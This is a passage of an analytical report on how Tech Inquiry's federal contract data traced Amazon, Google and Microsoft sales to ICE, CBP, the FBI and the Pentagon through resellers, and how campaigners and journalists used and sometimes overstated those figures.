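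Some contracts had a more specific purpose, such as Anduril's direct contract with CBP for "autonomous surveillance towers", which had a ceiling of $250 million. Palantir also sold directly to ICE's investigations branch. Poulson cited the campaign group Mijente's conclusion that Palantir's software had "played a key role" in arresting and deporting immigrants. Mijente based that conclusion on its own research, not on Palantir's rank among suppliers.

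ICE and CBP were still buying Big Tech products through resellers in 2026. Reader Supported News' *All the Ways Big Tech Fuels ICE and CBP*, a reprint of a WIRED article, reported that the agencies usually bought Microsoft's products through Dell. For Amazon's and Google's products, they tended to use less familiar companies such as Westwind Computer Products and Four Points, which Tech Inquiry had named six years earlier. When a reseller is involved, it is unclear whether the technology company knows that ICE or CBP is the customer.

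During the federal crackdown on immigration, CBP bought $38 million of Microsoft licences through Dell and nearly $39 million of Amazon's cloud services. ICE bought $25 million of Amazon's cloud services in one month and $530,000 of Google's. By September 2021, Tech Inquiry had found $57 million of Amazon purchases by CBP, spread over more than one order. Tech Inquiry counted only one reseller's sales, so the comparison with recent purchases is rough, but it suggests that the agencies' use of commercial cloud services has grown.

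The description in such a record determines what the record proves. A licence purchase shows that CBP paid for the right to use Microsoft's software, but not which officers used it or for what. ICE needs email and storage for immigration enforcement, but also for investigating drug trafficking and child exploitation.

Some descriptions are more informative because they connect a company's cloud to a particular office or database. Reader Supported News found payments linked to Enforcement and Removal Operations, the part of ICE that arrests and deports people, and to databases with information on subjects ranging from students to criminal cases. These records don't show that the cloud service helped officers choose whom to arrest. Showing that would require internal documents, usage data or testimony from people who worked with the system.

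Contract documents can show how an agency intends to use a product. The FOIA release on Google's sale to CBP, for example, showed that the company's AI was intended for use at border towers. But a statement of work only describes a plan, and agencies sometimes never use what they buy.

Poulson pointed to reports by The Wall Street Journal and VICE that the data broker Venntel had sold smartphone location data to ICE, CBP and the FBI. Because the product itself is information about people, the purchase alone is fairly strong evidence of an interest in surveillance, although it does not identify anyone the agencies tracked.

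### The FBI, federal prisons and police

Most of the evidence on police is about federal agencies. Poulson found that consulting firms were larger direct suppliers to the FBI than the technology giants were. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, ranked second. IBM and Perspecta were in the top 25. Google entered the top 500 only after Poulson added sales through intermediaries, and those sales were for a government version of its office software.

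Poulson also noticed FBI purchasing records marked "U//FOUO" (unclassified, for official use only), which the bureau had apparently published by accident. He ranked the Drug Enforcement Administration's suppliers too, but did not single out any technology company among them.

The Federal Bureau of Prisons bought several million dollars' worth of Amazon's cloud services through JHC Technology. The finding does not show what the bureau used them for, which could have been anything from payroll to inmate records.

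The Justice Department's International Criminal Investigative Training Assistance Program trains foreign police forces. It grew out of earlier police programmes, often explicitly anti-communist, run by the US Agency for International Development. Poulson found many awards from the programme to SAIC and its subsidiary Engility for police work in Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan.

In the purchasing data, the programme falls under the department's "Offices, Boards and Divisions". Microsoft entered the top ten suppliers to that unit once Poulson included sales through intermediaries. But the unit also buys for other parts of the department, so Microsoft's rank doesn't show whether any of its products went to foreign police training.

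Tech Inquiry has little evidence about American city, county and state police. FPDS and USAspending cover federal spending, so a city police department's own contract with Microsoft or Amazon would not appear in either. Poulson mentioned an allegation that Michigan State Police had used Cellebrite's phone-extraction tools for unlawful searches, but it came from outside reporting, not his data. By the time of the profile on ACRE's website, Tech Inquiry had begun adding purchasing records from Florida and New York State. Each state publishes its records differently, so the group had to adapt its software for each one.

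## How workers, campaigners and journalists used the findings

### Google's cloud at the border

In August 2020 CBP accepted a proposal to use Google's cloud services in the work of its Innovation Team, which tests new technology. The seller was Thundercat Technology, a reseller in Virginia. Tech Inquiry obtained the contract documents through a FOIA request, and The Intercept reported on them that October.

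The most informative document was a statement of work that listed what CBP wanted Google Cloud for: internet-connected devices, language processing, translation, an "Andril" image camera and any other forward-looking project. CBP confirmed that "Andril" was a misspelling of Anduril, whose towers on the Mexican border detect people and vehicles automatically.

The statement proves that CBP planned to use Google's cloud with Anduril's camera, but doesn't show how the two would work together or whether they ever did. The Intercept acknowledged this and noted that Google sold image-recognition software that would suit the towers. But Anduril's own software already seemed to recognise objects, so CBP may have wanted Google only for storage or computing power. Poulson went further than the document when he told The Intercept that Google was "comfortable with" the surveillance of migrants through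 its cloud AI.

Google declined to discuss the contract with The Intercept, but its employees began asking about it too. Thomas Kurian, head of Google's cloud division, told them that Google had no projects "associated with immigration enforcement at the southern border". Google confirmed a transcript of his remarks, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian tells employees it isn't helping with virtual border wall*. Kurian acknowledged that the statement of work had a long list of programmes that CBP might be testing, but said CBP had confirmed it was not testing Google's products for border enforcement.

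The document and the denial can both be true, since the document describes a plan and the denial describes what CBP was doing at the time. But the denial is weaker because Kurian was relying on the customer's word. Jacinta Gonzalez of Mijente, which campaigns against Palantir's work for ICE, made this objection in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google defends CBP work after employees question contract*, saying Google's employees should not accept the assurance in place of a full investigation.

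In April 2025, The Intercept's *Google Is Helping the Trump Administration Deploy AI Along the Mexican Border* reported on new documents, which it did not credit Tech Inquiry with finding. The documents described a CBP plan to upgrade older towers in Arizona made by the Israeli company Elbit, so that software could pick out people and vehicles without an officer watching the screen. The plan covered 50 towers with up to 100 cameras. IBM and a smaller company, Equitus, would supply the image analysis. Google's cloud would hold the surveillance data and run the Equitus software.

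This is much stronger evidence than the 2020 document, which only mentioned the Anduril camera in a list. The new documents included a diagram with Google's cloud at the centre of the system, and specified that CBP would send it metadata and selected still images from an initial 100 video streams. This was still a plan. However, the WIRED article that Reader Supported News reprinted cited a federal contracting entry, last updated in February 2025, according to which CBP's Google cloud environment already supported the "current infrastructure" of a set of Arizona towers. Dave Maass, who studies CBP's surveillance equipment at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told WIRED it was unclear how much CBP relied on Google.

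None of this shows that Kurian's statement was false when he made it in 2020, but Google would have trouble repeating it now. When The Intercept asked, the company did not address Kurian's denial. Instead, Jim Kelly, an executive in its public-sector business, replied that "Google Cloud is not on the contract". He said customers and partners could buy Google's off-the-shelf computing, storage and networking for their own use, much as they might use a mobile network or run their own hardware.

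The Intercept took the first part of this reply to mean that CBP was buying through a reseller. It called the comparison with hardware misleading, because a cloud service needs a constant connection to the supplier's computers. If Google objected to the work, it could easily stop CBP from using the service.

That is a good answer about hardware, which keeps running whatever its maker thinks of the buyer. Kelly's comparison with a mobile network is harder to dismiss, since a network also needs a continuing connection and few people blame a phone company for what the police say over it. Being able to cut off a customer doesn't by itself create a duty to do so. It would be more useful to know whether Google's engineers adapted anything for the towers, as they had for Project Maven, where they built the tracking software themselves, but The Intercept's account of the documents doesn't settle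 that.

### Press coverage of the 2020 report

Tech Inquiry's July 2020 report came out three months before the CBP story. In the NBC News article *Thousands of contracts highlight quiet ties between Big Tech and U.S. military*, Glaser presented it as information that workers had lacked. Thousands of technology employees had objected to military and police work over the previous two years, but they had struggled to learn which contracts their companies had. Glaser described the deals as not previously reported, which was a fair description of the news coverage, although most of the underlying records were already public.

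The Independent was less careful, reporting that Microsoft had thousands of subcontracts "with law enforcement" when Poulson's count also covered military and diplomatic agencies. In his radio interview with Stewart, Poulson said he was less interested in arguing over whether the technology companies' military work was big than in measuring it for each company. He also worried that Palantir and Anduril were getting all the attention while larger, quieter suppliers got most of the money.

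The trade publication Breaking Defense pointed out that most of the money in Poulson's data went to giant companies, even though the Pentagon had spent much of the previous decade courting small, agile start-ups. The report therefore supported two complaints, that Big Tech was too close to the military and that the military was too slow to buy from anyone else.

Google did not dispute the findings in its reply. Its spokesman, Ted Ladd, told NBC that the company was proud to work with federal agencies and would continue on projects consistent with its terms of service and AI Principles. The Independent asked Microsoft and Amazon for comment but printed no answer from either.

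Poulson argued in the newsletter of the Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group he belonged to, that workers had a right to know what they were building. In *The Tech Companies Building Weapons for War*, he recalled that when he was an academic, the Department of Energy had called all its work "stockpile stewardship" and avoided the phrase "weapons development". He wrote that DARPA reworded data-science problems to hide that their purpose was to make the military more lethal. He also regretted keeping quiet at Google during the protests over two defence contracts, Maven and Air Gap.

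Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise the Maven protests, made a similar point in Glaser's article. She said companies market their government work to their own staff, for instance by assuring them that a surveillance programme is for disaster relief, not drone targeting.

Purchasing data can correct only some of this. Engineers may know exactly what their software does without knowing who will buy it through a reseller. The records often identify the buyer but seldom how the software is used. An engineer with both kinds of information could work out much more than Tech Inquiry can from outside, which is probably the best argument for giving workers the data. The title of Poulson's article overstates what the data show, since so many of the contracts he counted were for office software.

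### "Big Tech Sells War"

The largest campaign to use Tech Inquiry's data began in September 2021, just before the twentieth anniversary of the 9/11 attacks. The activist groups ACRE, LittleSis and MPower Change launched "Big Tech Sells War", which argued that technology companies had profited from the war on terror. The campaign's website, *Digital destroyers*, combined figures from Tech Inquiry's online contract explorer with the reseller contracts from the 2020 report.

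The website counted at least $44.5 billion in contracts since 2004 by four departments (Defense, Homeland Security, State and Justice) for services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter. It described this money as "spent", but according to its note on methods, its dollar amounts are the "total potential contract value", which is the most the contracts allowed the departments to spend rather than what they spent.

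Viable Opposition (2022), a blog, copied the campaign's figures for the three largest suppliers. The table gives them in millions of dollars.

| Company | Defense | Homeland Security | State |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 42,719.2 | 266.6 | 248.4 |
| Amazon | 1,014.2 | 77.9 | 4.8 |
| Google | 16.5 | 2.1 | 4.7 |

The table omits the Justice Department because the blog lists the same sum for Amazon and Google, $27,606,234.89, which is probably a copying error.

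Microsoft's Pentagon contracts make up $42.7 billion of the $44.5 billion, or 96 per cent. Two of them, JEDI and the Army's augmented-reality headset contract, have maximum values that add up to about $32 billion and could account for three quarters of Microsoft's Pentagon total. The campaign did not say whether it had counted them, but both appear in its timeline, and the total probably could not have reached $42.7 billion without at least one of them.

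If the total does include JEDI, it counts $10 billion for a cancelled contract. Nix and Capaccio (2021) had reported the cancellation two months before the campaign began. According to the website, the money could have fed the whole population of Afghanistan 15 times over. That comparison doesn't work, because nobody could have spent the unused part of a contract ceiling on food.

The campaign warned that its figures were probably too low because some contracts are secret. The warning was right, at least about Amazon. The sales to CBP and US Citizenship and Immigration Services that Tech Inquiry traced through two resellers total more than $101 million, well above the campaign's $77.9 million for all of Homeland Security. But missing sales of that size are small compared with $32 billion in contract ceilings.

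News coverage mostly repeated the word "spent". Common Dreams (2021) quoted the campaign's sentence, and DW's *Big Tech profited from war on terror* (2021) reported that the Defense Department alone had spent $43.8 billion. Vice's *Big Tech Has Made Billions Off the 20-Year War on Terror* gave a slightly higher total of $44.7 billion because it included $244 million from GSA. Neither DW nor Vice said that the figures were ceilings.

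The campaign's counts of contracts avoid this problem. Vice reported, for example, that the number of Homeland Security contracts and subcontracts with the technology companies rose 50-fold from 2007 to 2019. But a count doesn't show the size of each contract, and a 50-fold rise is much less impressive if the starting number was tiny.

The website was more persuasive about individual contracts. In 2017, for example, Facebook sold $350,000 of advertising that promoted, among other things, a federally funded news outlet called "Extremism Watch". The sum is trivial for Facebook, but the purchase has a known purpose that readers can judge. The campaign's moral argument would have been nearly as strong without the $44.5 billion figure.

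MPower Change's petition *Big Tech* called on the five companies' chief executives to cut contracts supporting the war on terror, drop current bids and pay reparations. The groups had identified more than 200 people who had moved between the companies and the government, and they wanted tighter rules on this "revolving door". None of the five companies answered Vice's request for comment. JEDI ended before the campaign began, so its end was not a result of the campaign.

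### Researchers and other reporters

Poulson wrote in the Tech Workers Coalition newsletter that several groups of activists and journalists had used the report's tools or methods within two weeks, but he did not name them. American Dragnet, a later study by the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University, covered 40,715 ICE contracts from 2008 to 2021. The researchers used reports by Tech Inquiry and other groups to list surveillance suppliers, and used Tech Inquiry's list of corporate relationships to match each contractor to its parent company.

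The Georgetown researchers did not adopt Tech Inquiry's best-known technique. When ICE bought Amazon's cloud through a reseller, their study listed the purchase under the reseller rather than Amazon. The study also counted the money obligated under contracts rather than the contract ceilings, so its spending totals are safer to quote than those in "Big Tech Sells War". The researchers seem to have found the tedious work on company names more useful than the rankings that made the news.

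Caroline Haskins of Business Insider found in October 2021 that Amazon had sold its cloud services to ICE and CBP through third parties at least 16 times since 2015, and that Google had sold its products that way at least 28 times, according to Techdirt's *Google, Amazon, And Microsoft Are Using Third Party Companies To Sell Surveillance* (2021). Microsoft had done so more than 200 times since 2002, in addition to more than 100 direct sales. Inverse's *Amazon, Google, and Microsoft are still working with ICE and CBP* added that at least 26 of the three companies' contracts were still active. Neither summary mentions Tech Inquiry, so it is unclear whether Haskins used its data.

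Haskins's interviews offer some evidence of why the companies sell this way, which purchasing records can't show. ICE was planning a $300 million data-analysis system called RAVEn, and Haskins spoke to people who had attended an industry event that April. One said that, outside cloud work, Google usually avoided being the prime contractor because of possible conflicts of interest with other companies it worked with. That is an ordinary commercial motive, but Techdirt accused the companies of "getting better at hiding" their sales.

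The evidence that the companies knew about the sales is stronger. According to Techdirt's paraphrase, employees told Haskins that it was almost impossible not to know what resellers were doing with their companies' products. However, Inverse reported that the companies did not always know the details.

Haskins also wrote WIRED's 2026 analysis of ICE and CBP purchases. She searched federal contracting databases for the companies' names and for descriptions that mentioned them or used a recognisable shorthand, much as Poulson had in 2020. The article does not mention Tech Inquiry, and the similar method is weak evidence of influence, because searching the descriptions is an obvious step for a reporter who knows that resellers are involved.

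### Worker protests before and after the report

Technology workers were protesting against government contracts well before Tech Inquiry published anything about them. In August 2019, after CBP announced that it was looking for a cloud provider, Google employees asked the company to promise publicly not to work with immigration agencies, according to *Google Employees Demand That the Company Avoids Working for U.S. Border Agencies* (De Vynck, 2019). *Employees Demand Google Publicly Commit To Not Work With ICE* (Shahani, 2019) reported that more than a thousand had signed the request within a week. In June 2020, a month before the Tech Inquiry report came out, workers at Google and Microsoft petitioned their executives to end contracts with the police during the Black Lives Matter protests.

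Campaigners influenced Tech Inquiry's reporting more than it influenced them. Poulson said Mijente's earlier research on ICE's technology suppliers inspired his rankings. He told the Tech Workers Coalition's readers that he began the study because executives and defence officials were using the story of a "divide" to suppress workers' right to question their assignments.

The CBP contract is the clearest case of Tech Inquiry's work affecting a dispute inside a company. Google employees had already objected to working for the agency, and the FOIA release let them ask about a particular contract. A senior executive responded with a specific denial, which reporters could compare with new documents five years later, but Google kept selling to CBP.

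Workers also had limited power to change such decisions. In August 2021 Google told the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, that employees had no right to challenge its choice of clients. According to Vice, the company was defending its firing of workers who had protested.

Protests over immigration contracts resumed in early 2026. More than 800 Google employees signed a petition demanding that the company disclose and cancel all its contracts with ICE and CBP, and Amazon employees joined a demonstration outside its Seattle headquarters. Some Palantir employees asked for more information about the company's work for ICE, and the company told them they could learn more if they signed a non-disclosure agreement. WIRED's account does not connect these protests to Tech Inquiry, and a more obvious cause of the questions at Palantir is that federal immigration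 agents killed two people in Minneapolis. Google employees were still asking for disclosure almost six years after Tech Inquiry put its contract data online, perhaps because public records seldom explain what the agencies do with the software.
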